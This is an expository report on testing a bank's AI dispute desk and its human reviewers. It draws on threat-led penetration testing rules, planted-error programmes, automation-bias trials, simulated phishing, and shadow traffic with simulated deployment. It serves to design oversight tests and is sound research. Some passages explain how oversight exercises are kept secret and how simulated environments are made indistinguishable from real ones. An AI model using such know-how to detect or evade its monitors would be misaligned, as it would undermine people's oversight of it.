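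The process is slow. The Bank of England's indicative lengths for the four phases of CBEST add up to 34 weeks, but the Bank finds that the average project takes 9 to 12 months.

### Permission, prohibitions and the right to stop

Breaking into a computer without permission is a crime in many countries. CBEST testers need permission for the systems in scope to avoid breaching the UK's Computer Misuse Act. The ECB expects that a contract and the firm's full consent will remove many of the legal concerns, but it still tells firms to have lawyers check each test. EU rules require testers to carry insurance against their own misconduct and negligence.

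The European Commission prohibits testers from destroying equipment without authorisation, changing data in an uncontrolled way, attacking systems outside the scope or deliberately interrupting critical functions. Their tools need kill switches tied to the agreed scope and dates. After the test, they must remove any hidden access they created and securely delete the passwords they obtained.

The three sets of rules differ slightly on who can stop a test. Under the EU regulation, the leader of the control team can suspend it in exceptional circumstances that threaten data, assets or critical services. The ECB's guide allows a pause at any time, but only in agreement with the test manager. CBEST lets the control team order a temporary halt whenever it is worried about damage. For an AI exercise, the CBEST rule is the best one to follow, because wrong answers would continue to reach people while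 the organisers sought agreement.

Some attacks are too dangerous even with these safeguards. The Bank of England says some scenarios may fall outside CBEST, such as physical attacks and floods of traffic that overwhelm a service. For a destructive attack, the testers can stop once they could cause the damage. This proves the attack was possible but does not show how the firm would have coped with the consequences.

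### What the tests find and what they demand

The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) summarises 13 assessments. Testers exploited unpatched systems, weak passwords, excessive access rights and poorly tuned alarms. Some employees kept passwords in spreadsheets, and some helpdesks barely checked who was calling. The regulators counted 469 successful tactics in total, an average of 36 per assessment.

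That number is hard to interpret, because the review does not give the number of failed attempts or the number of firms with each weakness, and the firms are not a random sample. The findings are good evidence that the tests uncover serious problems, including some in staff behaviour that a software scan would miss, but without a comparison to similar untested firms, they are not evidence that tested firms suffer fewer real attacks.

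The firms rated their own threat intelligence more favorably, with average scores above target in all four areas. The two results measure different things, since a firm can understand its likely attackers well and still keep passwords in a spreadsheet. But a supervisor who saw only the scores would have had a much more positive view of the firms.

The European Commission warns that the tests themselves could cause crashes, interrupt services, damage critical systems, and lose, alter or disclose data. It does not say how often any of this has happened.

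The tests are also expensive enough that the ECB treats one every three years as the norm. Under the EU's staffing rules, a team of outside testers normally has at least three members, one of whom has five years' experience. Three testers working full time for the minimum 12 weeks would put in 36 person-weeks, a rough estimate that excludes the research company, the control team and the repairs.

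### When several firms share a provider

A bank can authorise an attack on its own systems, but it may depend on a technology provider that also serves hospitals or shops. If including the provider in a test could harm these other customers, DORA allows a pooled test, in which the provider hires an outside tester and several financial firms take part, one of which directs the work. At least one scenario must include the provider's own systems. The financial firms remain fully responsible for the effects of the test.

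A pooled test could include a company that supplies language models to several banks, but the ECB expects to use pooled tests only in exceptional cases, when a bank proposes one and the provider is willing. Even then, the testers would look for a way into the provider's systems. They would not degrade the model for every bank at once, a shared failure that no bank can create alone.

### How much of this applies to a failing model

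CBEST and its successors show that firms can run secret tests on critical live systems under supervision. The same secrecy would work for an AI exercise. A bank could tell only a control team that its dispute desk was about to receive wrong answers, and put one member of that team where the reviewers' reports arrive. If a reviewer correctly reported the errors, that person could stop the report from leading to a public announcement or the replacement of a healthy model.

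A firm's consent to a penetration test is a weaker precedent for injecting AI faults. A firm that agrees to a break-in accepts most of the risk itself, and the testers may not deliberately interrupt its critical functions. If the desk quotes 60 days instead of 120, the person harmed is a customer, and the bank cannot consent on the customer's behalf. The injected fault also does harm as soon as it works, whereas a tester can reach a flag without damaging anything. Penetration tests therefore show that a firm can safely let testers get close to causing a failure, but they are much weaker evidence that it can safely let the failure happen.

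The right to stop the test is similarly limited. The organisers can switch off a proxy in seconds, but a customer who has already read the wrong deadline may have given up a valid claim. If the AI system's performance really deteriorated, there would also be no attacker to call off and no list of actions to reverse. Searching for an intruder gives staff no practice at noticing that kind of deterioration.

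The length of the attack phase would also be hard to copy. Suppose the bank secretly lowered the desk's accuracy from 90% to 85% for 12 weeks. At 12,000 conversations a day, seven days a week, this would cause about 50,000 extra wrong outcomes. Limiting the fault to 1% of conversations would still cause about 500.

Articles 26 and 27 of the EU's DORA cover outsourced technology that supports a critical function, which can include a language model, although they do not mention AI. Supervisors' published findings have so far included little about AI. The Bank of England's review, last updated in January 2026, mentions AI as a source of increased exposure for firms and as a tool for attackers, but reports no test of a firm's own models.

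If the dispute desk counted as a critical function, an attack on its rules would fit the compulsory scenario on corrupted data. On the live system, the testers would try to reach the file that contains the 120-day limit and prove that they could edit it, for example by adding a harmless comment that the control team had approved. They would then stop. To see what happens once security has failed, the bank could change the limit to 60 days on its test copy and check whether the reviewers noticed.

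An employee could make the same change by accident, and other parts of DORA are more useful for this kind of failure. Article 28 requires firms' plans for leaving a provider to account for a decline in the quality of its service. Article 24 requires firms to run appropriate tests at least once a year on all systems that support critical functions, and Article 25 lists scenario-based and end-to-end tests among the options. Neither article requires secrecy or a live system, so the bank could count an exercise on its test copy towards this yearly programme.

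## Planting known errors to test the people who check AI output

If the bank changes a time limit on its test copy and somebody reports it, the bank knows that its reviewers caught that fault on that day, but not how many wrong replies they had already approved or whether they would do as well next month. To measure either, the bank needs to plant many separate errors and record where each one is.

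A planted error is an item that organisers know is wrong and place in a real stream of work to measure whether a checker catches it. It tests whether people do the checking that is already part of their job, whereas a phishing lure, a fake email that a security team sends to its own colleagues, tests whether they do something they should avoid. It also differs from a training example, which is meant to teach and which the trainee knows is an example.

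### Fake threats in real luggage

Airport screeners search X-ray images for bombs, guns and knives, which almost never appear. Threat image projection adds a stored image of such an item to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag, usually for 1 to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether the item was fake. If it was, the screener inspects the X-ray again without it, since the bag could also contain a real threat. Otherwise, staff search the bag.

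Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million planted threats that 728 screeners saw at a European airport over four years. They wanted to know how many threats a screener must see before the score reflects skill more than luck. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people. If a test has reliability r, a test k times as long has reliability

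kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

About 100 planted threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough to compare groups. For decisions about individuals, such as compulsory retraining, Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8, which required 214 threats on average. The number of threats needed rose over the four years because more screeners scored close to the maximum, which made them harder to tell apart. They may have become more skilled, or may have come to recognise the images.

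The airport also sent people through security with real prohibited items. In 1,184 of these covert tests, screeners found 79% of the items. Screeners who scored well on planted threats also did better in the covert tests, so planted-threat scores do reflect some real detection ability. However, the average score was higher on planted threats, and Buser and colleagues warn against expecting a screener who detects 90% of them to detect 90% of real threats.

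Screeners can sometimes tell that a projected bomb is fake because it seems to pass through the heel of a shoe or lies at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, showed 600 images with projected threats to 83 screeners. The odd angle, which appeared in about one image in six, made a threat easier to find, but they estimate that removing it would raise the airport's miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%. Leaving out the simplest bags lowered the detection rate by about ten percentage points. A bank that plants errors should therefore worry at least as much about making them too easy to spot as about making them look fake.

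Detection also varies over a shift. CASRA (2018), a Swiss security research centre, describes a study in which screeners with a high workload began to miss more planted threats after ten minutes, and their detection rate then fell more steeply. Planted errors should therefore be spread over the whole shift.

### Mock cases in a crime laboratory

The Houston Forensic Science Center, which mainly serves the city's police, began slipping mock cases into its casework in 2015. A separate quality team prepares them. For a drink-driving case, it buys blood with a known alcohol content, invents a driver and submits the tubes in an ordinary police kit. As with errors planted in AI output, the organisers know the right answer and the analyst does not know that the case is a test. However, most of the mock cases contain no planted error, and they test the people who produce an answer rather than those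 who check one.

Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2019), in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*, report 901 completed mock cases up to the end of 2018, all with satisfactory results. Analysts recognised 51 of them as mock cases. Sometimes the handwriting on the form was too neat for a police officer, so the quality team began writing with their non-dominant hands. In another case, the fingerprints on a crowbar were in places where nobody would hold it. Analysts who spot a mock case and explain how they knew get a gift card, while those who guess wrong pay a dollar. The explanations give the team a list of flaws to fix, but the reward also encourages analysts to look for tests.

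With no failures in 901 cases, the true failure rate is probably below about 0.33% (3 divided by 901), provided the mock cases resemble real ones. That figure depends on what counts as satisfactory. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports on 51 mock cases in which examiners compared bullets and cartridge cases. No examiner declared a false match or a false mismatch, but 225 of the 529 comparisons with a definite right answer (43%) ended as "inconclusive", which the laboratory accepts if the evidence is poor. Among pairs from different guns, the share was 74%. Some of the evidence was deliberately difficult, so many of these answers may have been justified, but a score that counts only wrong answers doesn't show how often examiners reached no conclusion.

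The answer key can also be wrong. One analyst correctly reported methamphetamine in a sample that was supposed to be pure cocaine, because the quality team had contaminated it.

### Wrong AI advice in front of professionals

Reviewers at the dispute desk see the model's answer before they form their own view, which can make it harder to notice a mistake. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion too readily.

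In an early study, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with help from what they presented as an AI system. They made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) describes a smaller experiment in which nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. Some of the AI's findings were false alarms, and the table shows how often readers rated those scans as unremarkable.

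| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly, AI right | Mammograms rated correctly, AI wrong | False-alarm scans rated unremarkable, without AI | The same scans, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| A lot | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Experience helped in both experiments, but it did not fully protect the mammogram readers, and the unchanged figure in the last row is based on only 30 readings. A bank should therefore not exempt its senior reviewers from testing.

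The mammogram experiment used a simulated AI system. In July 2026, Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham published results for a commercial tool that made its own mistakes. Ten readers examined 60 cases alone and again six weeks later with the tool. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, their median detection rate for cancers the tool missed fell from 71% to 39%. But when the tool flagged healthy tissue, readers correctly cleared more cases than they had alone (39% against 21%). The tool seems to have misled readers mainly when it gave no warning, and most wrong replies at the dispute desk also come without one.

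Training in AI does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour AI course worked through six invented cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT. Those who received advice with planted errors scored significantly lower than the others, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The newsletter AI-Rx gives the scores as 73.3% for the group that received planted errors and 84.9% for the other group.

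*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial with 72 physicians, found that a warning helped. Half the physicians saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9 points. The traffic light would fail if the other models made the same mistake as ChatGPT, and models' errors are often correlated.

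Programmers have similar trouble. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people worked on tasks with an AI agent whose output was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes silently defective. Participants who missed the silent defects were often highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others found evidence of the defect but misread it. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display of an agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully change their accuracy. A bank that redesigns its review screen therefore cannot rely on reviewers' opinions of whether it works.

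None of these experiments tested customer-service reviewers. Checking a time limit against a rulebook is easier than reading a mammogram. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), a review of AI in medical education, notes that people defer to an algorithm more when its output is harder to verify. The bank might therefore do better than these figures on time limits, but no better on disputes that require judgement.

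### People miss more when errors are rare

People are more likely to miss things that rarely appear, an effect psychologists have studied in visual search since at least 2005. One likely reason is that after hundreds of sound items, people stop looking sooner and want stronger evidence before they object. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (2024) raises the reverse possibility for radiologists, whose threshold may shift without their noticing when a list contains more cancers than usual.

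A test with frequent errors therefore overstates vigilance. In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, the AI was wrong on 30% of the later mammograms. For physicians who received planted errors, it was wrong on half the cases. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, cautions against applying the mammogram figures directly to practice. Readers could perform worse in practice, where errors are rarer. The 12 mistakes in 40 mammograms might also have made some readers suspicious, or a real tool might earn more trust than an unfamiliar one.

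Airports plant threats to make them less rare, which is meant to keep screeners alert, and the screeners know that the programme exists. The score therefore measures how screeners perform when they work with planted threats every day. If an airport stopped planting them, detection would probably fall, and the airport would no longer have a score that could show the drop.

The dispute desk cannot practically plant errors as rarely as real ones occur. If one reviewed conversation in 1,000 contained a wrong limit, reviewers reading 240 a day would need 167 days to see 40 of them. Planting all 40 in one day would make about one conversation in six wrong, and the reviewers would soon notice. At 2.9%, the rate at the airport Buser and colleagues studied, the bank would plant seven a day and finish in about six days. This is a reasonable compromise, but the test is more likely to overstate than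 understate the share of real errors that reviewers catch.

### Forty planted errors at the dispute desk

Suppose the reviewers catch 28 of the 40, a catch rate of 70%. The usual 95% interval for a proportion p from n trials, in the version that works well for small samples, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

If reviewers catch 28 of 40 planted errors, the 95% Wilson confidence interval for their catch rate runs from 54.6% to 81.9%. The bank can reject a claim that its reviewers catch nine in ten errors of this kind, but it can't tell whether they catch six in ten or eight in ten. If they caught 34 of another 40 after extra training, the improvement could still be due to chance.

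The formula assumes that the 40 results are independent, but they are not if some reviewers are much better than others. Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, had a similar problem when testing AI code reviewers on planted defects. One set-up found 22 of 24 defects and another found 14, a difference that looked significant (p = 0.017). But the 24 results came from running the same eight cases three times, and allowing for this raised p to 0.0625, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. At the desk, suppose eight reviewers see five planted errors each, and results from the same reviewer have a correlation of 0.2. The 40 results then give only as much information as 40 / (1 + 4 × 0.2), or about 22, independent results, and the interval widens to between 49% and 85%.

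Five errors are far too few to judge an individual reviewer. To reach the airport's 100 per person, the desk would have to plant 800, which would take almost four months at seven a day. The 70% also applies only to the conversations that reviewers read, one in 50, so the desk would catch about 1.4% of all the wrong limits that customers receive.

The catch rate can help estimate how many real errors the reviewers missed. If they find 14 real wrong limits in the same six days, the conversations they read probably contained about 20 (14 / 0.7). Uncertainty in the catch rate alone means the number could be anywhere from 17 to 26. If real errors are harder to spot than planted ones, as they were at the airport, the true number is higher.

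A reviewer who rejected every reply would catch all 40, so the bank should also count how often reviewers reject replies that a second person has confirmed as correct. The airport's system did not record false alarms in a usable form, so Buser and colleagues could not distinguish skill at detection from a readiness to press the button.

### Withdrawing each error before a customer sees it

A planted error is safest when it appears only on the reviewer's screen. The bank shows the reviewer an altered copy of the reply, while its software can send the customer only the real one. A proxy or a simple substitution can make the copy. The bank also needs to plan what happens to each copy after the review.

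| What the reviewer does | What happens to the altered copy | What happens to the real reply |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects it and names the wrong limit | The software deletes it and records a catch | Another reviewer checks it |
| Rejects it for another reason, such as tone | The software deletes it and records a miss | Another reviewer checks it |
| Approves it | The software deletes it and records a miss | Another reviewer checks it |
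| Reports it to a supervisor or tries to contact the customer | An organiser steps in, explains and records the result | Another reviewer checks it |
| Does nothing for an hour | The software deletes it and records no result | It returns to the queue |

The second row matters because a reviewer who rejects an output may not have spotted the planted error. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), a breast-imaging simulation, counted trainee doctors as misled only if their answer matched the AI's wrong suggestion. The bank should write a similarly exact rule for what counts as a catch before it plants the first error.

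The last column follows the airport's practice of inspecting the bag again. The real reply may contain a mistake of its own, and without a second check the test would replace the reply's only review. Sending the reply to another reviewer also lets the bank delay feedback until the end of the six days. Immediate feedback, as at the airport, teaches reviewers as they work but reveals that a test is under way, so it suits a permanent programme better.

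Deleting the copy does not remove contents that have already spread. The Houston laboratory keeps mock DNA profiles out of the national database by comparing profiles with an internal list of staff and purchased samples. It also keeps mock cartridge cases out of the national ballistics network. When the quality team uses a police officer's name on a request, it tells the officer, who might otherwise reveal the test by denying knowledge of the case. The bank should likewise keep planted errors out of its complaint figures, reports to managers and any examples it uses to improve the model. At the end of each day, an organiser should check that the number of copies deleted matches the number planted and search outgoing messages for the altered text. If any copy is missing, planting should stop until someone finds it.

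## Unannounced drills and simulated phishing

The bank has to decide how much to tell its reviewers before it plants errors in their work. An exercise can be "unannounced" in at least four ways, which people often confuse.

| What the organisers do | Example at the dispute desk |
|---|---|
| Hide the timing | Staff know that the model will quote a 60-day limit one afternoon in March, but not which afternoon |
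| Hide the content | Staff know that something will go wrong on Tuesday at 10:00, but not whether the model will stop, slow down or give wrong answers |
| Hide the existence | Wrong limits reach reviewers who have never heard that the bank runs such exercises |
| Actively deceive | A reviewer reports a wrong limit, and a supervisor who knows about the exercise replies that the provider has checked the model and found nothing wrong |

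Simulated phishing involves both withholding information and lying. Staff usually know that their employer sends fake emails, but they don't know when the emails will arrive or what they will contain, and each email is itself a lie. A planted wrong answer is a milder deception. The bank presents altered text as the model's own, but the reviewers' job is to doubt such text, and nobody has vouched for it. The supervisor's false reassurance is worse because staff need to be able to believe the supervisor in a real incident.

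### What the phishing experiments tested

The largest body of evidence on unannounced tests of staff comes from simulated phishing. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) analysed a test at a company with more than 56,000 employees, which sent eight fake phishing emails to each of 14,733 of them at random times between July 2019 and October 2020. Half the participants saw a training page if they fell for an email, for example by entering a password, and the other half did not. The half with training fell for the emails 2,730 times (about 4.6% of emails), compared with 2,155 times (about 3.7%) in the other half.

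One reason may be that the training page made some participants feel safe. In a questionnaire that 151 participants completed, 43% of those who remembered the page said it had. The company did not make anyone read the page, so compulsory training might have worked better.

Ho, Mirian and colleagues found a small benefit from training in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*. In 2023, UC San Diego Health, a large Californian healthcare organisation, sent fake phishing emails to 19,789 employees about once a month for eight months. Four randomly chosen groups saw different kinds of training page when they clicked, and a fifth saw only an error message. On average, the trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the fifth group. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds. Employees who completed an interactive lesson had 19% lower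 odds of clicking later than those who left theirs unfinished. Those who finished may have been more conscientious, but employees who completed a non-interactive page showed no such advantage, which is some evidence that the interactive lesson itself helped.

The choice of email affected click rates far more than the training did. 1.8% of recipients clicked on a request to reset an Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on a notice about vacation policy. Similarly, if the bank planted obvious errors in spring and subtle ones in autumn, the dispute desk's catch rate could fall even if its reviewers had improved.

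Both experiments tested the training. Because the untrained groups also received unannounced emails, the results do not show whether surprise tests make people more careful, or how the same people would have behaved if warned.

More recently, *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) suggests that failing a test can make people more likely to fail the next one. The study covered 17 phishing campaigns among 19,341 university employees. Those who clicked on one fake email clicked on the next 20.0% of the time, compared with 9.3% for those who had not clicked. Much of this gap exists because some people are always more likely to click. After adjusting for such differences, the researchers estimate that a click raised the chance of another by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. They suggest employees may have learned that clicking was harmless, because it led only to a friendly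 educational page.

The effect nearly disappeared when the page explained which emotion or mental shortcut the email had exploited and urged people to report such emails. However, the university used that kind of explanation only after emails that appealed to curiosity, which had weaker after-effects anyway, so the type of email may explain part of the reduction.

### How defenders of the tests reply

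Roger Grimes, who works for KnowBe4, which sells phishing simulations and training, responds to Ho and colleagues in *Does cybersecurity awareness training deliver any value?* and acknowledges his bias. He argues that such studies are limited and do not run tests at least once a month, as his company recommends. But the hospital tests were roughly monthly, so frequency is unlikely to explain the result. He also says that fewer than 3% of KnowBe4's customers have had a data breach while customers, whereas four in ten companies have one each year. Companies that buy training may also take other precautions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training.

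KnowBe4 reports much larger improvements than the randomised trials do. Across 42 million simulations, KnowBe4 (2026) reports that the share of employees likely to fall for an email drops from 33.2% before training to 4.2% after a year. That is a fall of 87%, although the company's headline says 79%. The report describes no untrained comparison group, and a change in the emails alone could produce a fall of this size, since the most effective email at the hospital drew 17 times as many clicks as the least effective one. Tóth (2025), in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, followed more than 1,300 employees at 20 organisations for a year and reports that successful compromises halved within six months. The randomised trials are a better guide to the effect of training because they compare people who received the same emails over the same period.

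A better defence is that clicks are the wrong measure. *Phake phishing*, by the security company Sophos, notes the criticism that the hospital trial looked only at click rates. *Phishing Research Challenges Conventional Security Awareness Testing* (Townsend, 2026) reports on an analysis of 2.47 million simulated attacks that supports counting leaked passwords and reports to the security team as well. An organisation may need only one early report to block an attack for everyone. In the study by Lain and colleagues, about 10% of the reports arrived within five minutes of the email, and employees kept reporting at a steady rate for 15 months. Similarly, one reviewer at the dispute desk who reports a wrong limit can protect every later customer.

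### The argument for secrecy

The case for keeping a test secret has three premises. People behave differently when they expect a test, the difference matters for what the organisers want to measure, and deceiving people does little irreparable harm.

Airline pilots handled familiar emergencies much less well when the emergencies came in an unexpected form, so it is reasonable to think that expectation changes behaviour. This supports hiding the date and content of an exercise more than hiding its existence. Staff in both large phishing experiments knew that their employer sent fake emails, and 56% of the hospital's employees still clicked on at least one. Neither experiment included people who had never heard of the tests, so the results don't show how much difference more secrecy would have made. A bank can find out part of the answer by telling a random half of its reviewers the exact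 dates of planted errors and comparing the two halves' catch rates. Reviewers who talk to each other would blur the difference, so it would be better to group them by shift or office.

A bank that wants to know whether reviewers notice a wrong limit cannot tell them where it is. Secrecy adds much less if the bank wants to know whether a report reaches an engineer, or who has the authority to turn off the model. Google's *On Fire Drills and Phishing Tests* (2024) proposes replacing surprise tests with announced drills, in which recipients get an email labeled as a fake, with instructions to report it. The security team then measures how many people report it and how quickly. The dispute desk could do the same with a reply marked "This is a drill. The limit should be 120 days. Please report it."

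Google compares surprise phishing tests to early fire-evacuation tests. Some of those were held without warning and were more likely to injure people than to improve survival. Better exits and sprinklers did more good. The comparison is fair for practising a known response, but it doesn't cover noticing an AI's wrong answer, which comes with no equivalent of a fire alarm.

Google also says that staff have flooded its incident-response team with thousands of needless reports during tests. It adds that some rules require companies to let fake emails past their normal defences, and that an attacker could use such an exception if somebody forgot to remove it. A bank that exempts its fault-injecting proxy from monitoring takes the same risk.

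The last premise, that the harm is small and repairable, is often true of an ordinary fake email. Lain and colleagues considered the risk to participants minimal because employees receive real phishing emails anyway, but acknowledged that such tests can waste time and create distrust. The company still cancelled one planned email, which imitated a fraudulent request from the chief executive, because it caused unwanted confusion. Tests at other organisations have done much more damage.

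### Three exercises that cost trust

In December 2020, the web-hosting company GoDaddy sent employees an email that falsely promised a $650 holiday bonus and asked them to fill in their details. About 500 people fell for it. Two days later, the company told them they had failed a phishing test and would have to repeat their security training. GoDaddy apologised after the story became public. A real attacker might well promise a bonus, but Sophos advises against pretexts about financial hardship or job security, arguing that the loss of trust outweighs any benefit. It also warns that punishing people who fail makes them resentful.

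In August 2024, the University of California, Santa Cruz sent a simulated phishing email that looked like an emergency notice. It claimed that a staff member who had returned from South Africa had Ebola. The university apologised and acknowledged that the message had caused unnecessary panic and might undermine trust in public health messages. The email also did harm beyond the people who clicked, because anyone who remembered it had a reason to hesitate over the next genuine warning.

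The most serious case was an armed-attack drill on 21 December 2022 at the Hawthorn Center, a state psychiatric hospital for children in Michigan. Becker's Hospital Review's *Michigan HHS to pay $13M after unannounced shooter drill at psych hospital* reports that a supervisor told two labourers to play the intruders and check that people had locked their doors and hidden. Someone at the front desk announced over the speakers that two armed men were in the building and that shots had been fired. The Associated Press' *Michigan is paying $13M after shooter drill terrified psychiatric hospital for kids* (2024) describes how people hid under desks, sent messages to their families and called the emergency services.

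The hospital had not told the patients or most of the staff. It had also not told the four police agencies that responded to the calls, according to ClickOnDetroit's *State pays $13M settlement for unannounced active shooter drill* (2024), so the officers had good reason to believe the two labourers were armed. Michigan agreed to pay $13 million to 50 patients and 90 employees, according to Campus Safety's *Michigan to Pay $13 Million Settlement* (2024). A judge approved the settlement in October 2024. Because the case ended in a settlement, it set no general rule about when an unannounced drill is unlawful.

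A debriefing can correct a false belief, but it cannot undo hours of fear or provide a bonus that a fake message promised. It also comes too late for outsiders who have already acted on the false information. Organisers of an AI exercise should therefore avoid threats to pay, jobs or safety, such as a fake announcement that the model will replace the desk's reviewers. They should also never send false messages through genuine warning channels, such as the address the bank uses to tell staff that the model is unsafe.

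### How an AI exercise could affect later behaviour

Staff who know that the bank plants wrong answers may dismiss a real one as a drill. Suppose the bank plants seven errors among the 240 conversations that reviewers read each day, and one real conversation in 1,000 contains a wrong limit. The reviewers then see about 0.24 real errors a day. If real and planted errors are equally easy to spot, about 97% of those they catch are planted. A reviewer who assumed that every error was a drill would usually be right, but might dismiss the first sign of a real failure.

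The bank should ask reviewers to report every error in the same way, rather than guess which ones are real. The organisers can then use their log to pick out the real ones. This seems to work for phishing. In Lain and colleagues' experiment, 11,035 of the 14,401 emails that participants reported (77%) were simulated, yet reporting did not tail off. Employees who were told they had correctly reported a malicious email were also more likely to report again. That comparison was not fully random, since people had to make a correct report to receive the confirmation, but confirming good reports takes little effort.

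Planted errors may also make staff distrust a model that works. Reviewers learn that their employer has altered a tool they rely on, whereas phishing tests teach people that strangers may lie to them. Reviewers may wonder whether their employer is still altering the tool, and might then reject correct replies or settle every dispute by hand.

Some of this distrust may be useful if the reviewers had been approving replies without reading them. The bank can tell useful caution from overreaction by comparing how often reviewers reject correct replies before and after they learn about the exercise. If the rate rose from 2% to 5%, for example, reviewers who see 240 correct replies a day would reject about seven more of them. If the increase lasted and reviewers didn't catch a larger share of the faulty replies, the exercise would have made them slower without making them more accurate.

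If a real failure happens during an exercise, a colleague may tell the first reviewer who reports it that it is only the drill. Organisers therefore need a phrase that everyone knows beforehand to mean "this is real", and they should never use it in the scenario.

### Ways to limit the deception

Organisers can preserve much of the surprise without hiding the exercise completely.

| Measure | What it achieves | Its weakness |
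|---|---|---|
| Announce a window of several weeks | Staff know that an exercise is coming but not on which day | They may be more alert throughout the window |
| Ask for general consent in advance | Staff can object to certain topics or methods before anyone uses them | Employees may not feel free to refuse their employer |
| Inform some supervisors | Someone can stop a report from reaching the police, the press or a regulator | Supervisors may drop hints or react differently from usual |
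| Debrief promptly | False beliefs last hours or days instead of months | Staff who have already taken part may warn those who have not |

A longer window preserves more surprise. If the bank plants errors on six days within an eight-week window, any given day has about a one in nine chance of being a test day. Few people can stay unusually alert for eight weeks at those odds. If the six days fell within a one-week window, almost every day would be a test day, and the bank would be measuring the reviewers at their most careful.

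General consent is more meaningful if it comes with limits. Lain and colleagues report that the company in their experiment told staff that tests might happen, but did not seek informed consent for the emails in the experiment or debrief the participants afterwards. At the hospital that Ho and colleagues studied, employees had an assurance that their results would not affect their employment, and the bank should give the same assurance. However, staff cannot consent on behalf of customers.

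The Hawthorn Center most clearly needed supervisors who knew about the drill. Such supervisors do the same job as the control team in a threat-led penetration test. At the bank, the people who know about the exercise should include a supervisor on every shift, the person who handles calls to the model's provider, and whoever would speak to the press.

The best way to test reviewers with planted errors is to tell them once a year that the bank runs such tests and which subjects it will avoid, then announce an eight-week window and keep the days and the errors secret. Supervisors should treat each report as genuine until the organisers have checked the log, and should never give a false all-clear. On the last afternoon, the organisers should tell every reviewer which errors they planted, which ones the model made itself, and how accurate the model was during those days. Reviewers need the accuracy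 figure to judge how far to trust the replies the bank did not alter.

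## Shadow traffic, staging copies and digital twins

Reviewers can agree in advance to planted errors, but the bank's customers haven't agreed to them, so most faults belong in a setting that no customer can reach. With shadow traffic, the bank sends a copy of each real request to a second, faulty system and records the answers but never acts on them. A staging copy is a separate installation of the service with test data, like the dispute desk's test copy. A digital twin is a model of the service, its users and its links to other companies, which the bank keeps updating to match the real ones.

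### How shadow traffic works

The gateway returns the real model's answer to each request as usual, but also sends a copy of the request down a second path, where a proxy or stand-in model supplies the fault. In Istio, networking software that can make such copies, the user chooses what share of the traffic to copy, and each copy carries the label "-shadow" in its header. Istio discards the answers to these copies, and so does Envoy Gateway, according to *HTTPRoute Request Mirroring*. A bank that wants to study those answers has to log them on the second path.

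Shadow traffic makes small losses of accuracy much easier to measure, because both models answer the same requests. With a full copy of the desk's traffic, detecting a fall from 90% to 85% takes about 280 disputes, which arrive in 17 minutes. Detecting the same fall with a 1% group of live customers takes 68 hours. If each dispute ends in a yes or no, someone has to grade only the 25 or so on which the models disagree.

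The main danger is that a copied request has real effects. If it reaches the tool that issues refunds, the customer gets the money twice. The payment and messaging tools can reject any request with the shadow label, but the model still needs a response to continue. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used a language model to invent the responses of a coding agent's tools. A second model then tried to tell the simulated runs from real ones. It mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time at first. That rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the simulator had access to the original conversation, the code as it stood that day, past tool responses and read-only network services.

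Sharing parts between the live and copied paths causes subtler problems. Google's *Canarying Releases* warns that if both paths use the same cache, the second finds answers already stored and looks faster than it is. An altered answer in the cache could also reach a real customer. A full copy doubles the desk's 48,000 model calls a day, and if both paths share one account with the provider, the copies can use up the rate limit and cause a real outage.

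### After the first altered reply

Suppose a customer asks whether she can still dispute a payment made 75 days ago. The live desk says yes, and she goes on to describe the charge. On the shadow path, the model's reply is that she is too late. Her next message doesn't fit that reply, and nobody can know what she would have written in response to it.

The organisers can restart the shadow path from the real conversation before every reply, which keeps each request realistic but limits the test to one reply at a time. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI did much the same with about 1.3 million recorded ChatGPT conversations. They kept the history, had a new model write only the next reply, and used the results to forecast how often that model would misbehave after release. Simulating further turns did not noticeably improve their forecasts in early trials. This suggests that testing one reply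 at a time may be enough to count bad replies, but it would not show the harm at the dispute desk, which happens when a customer reads the reply and gives up.

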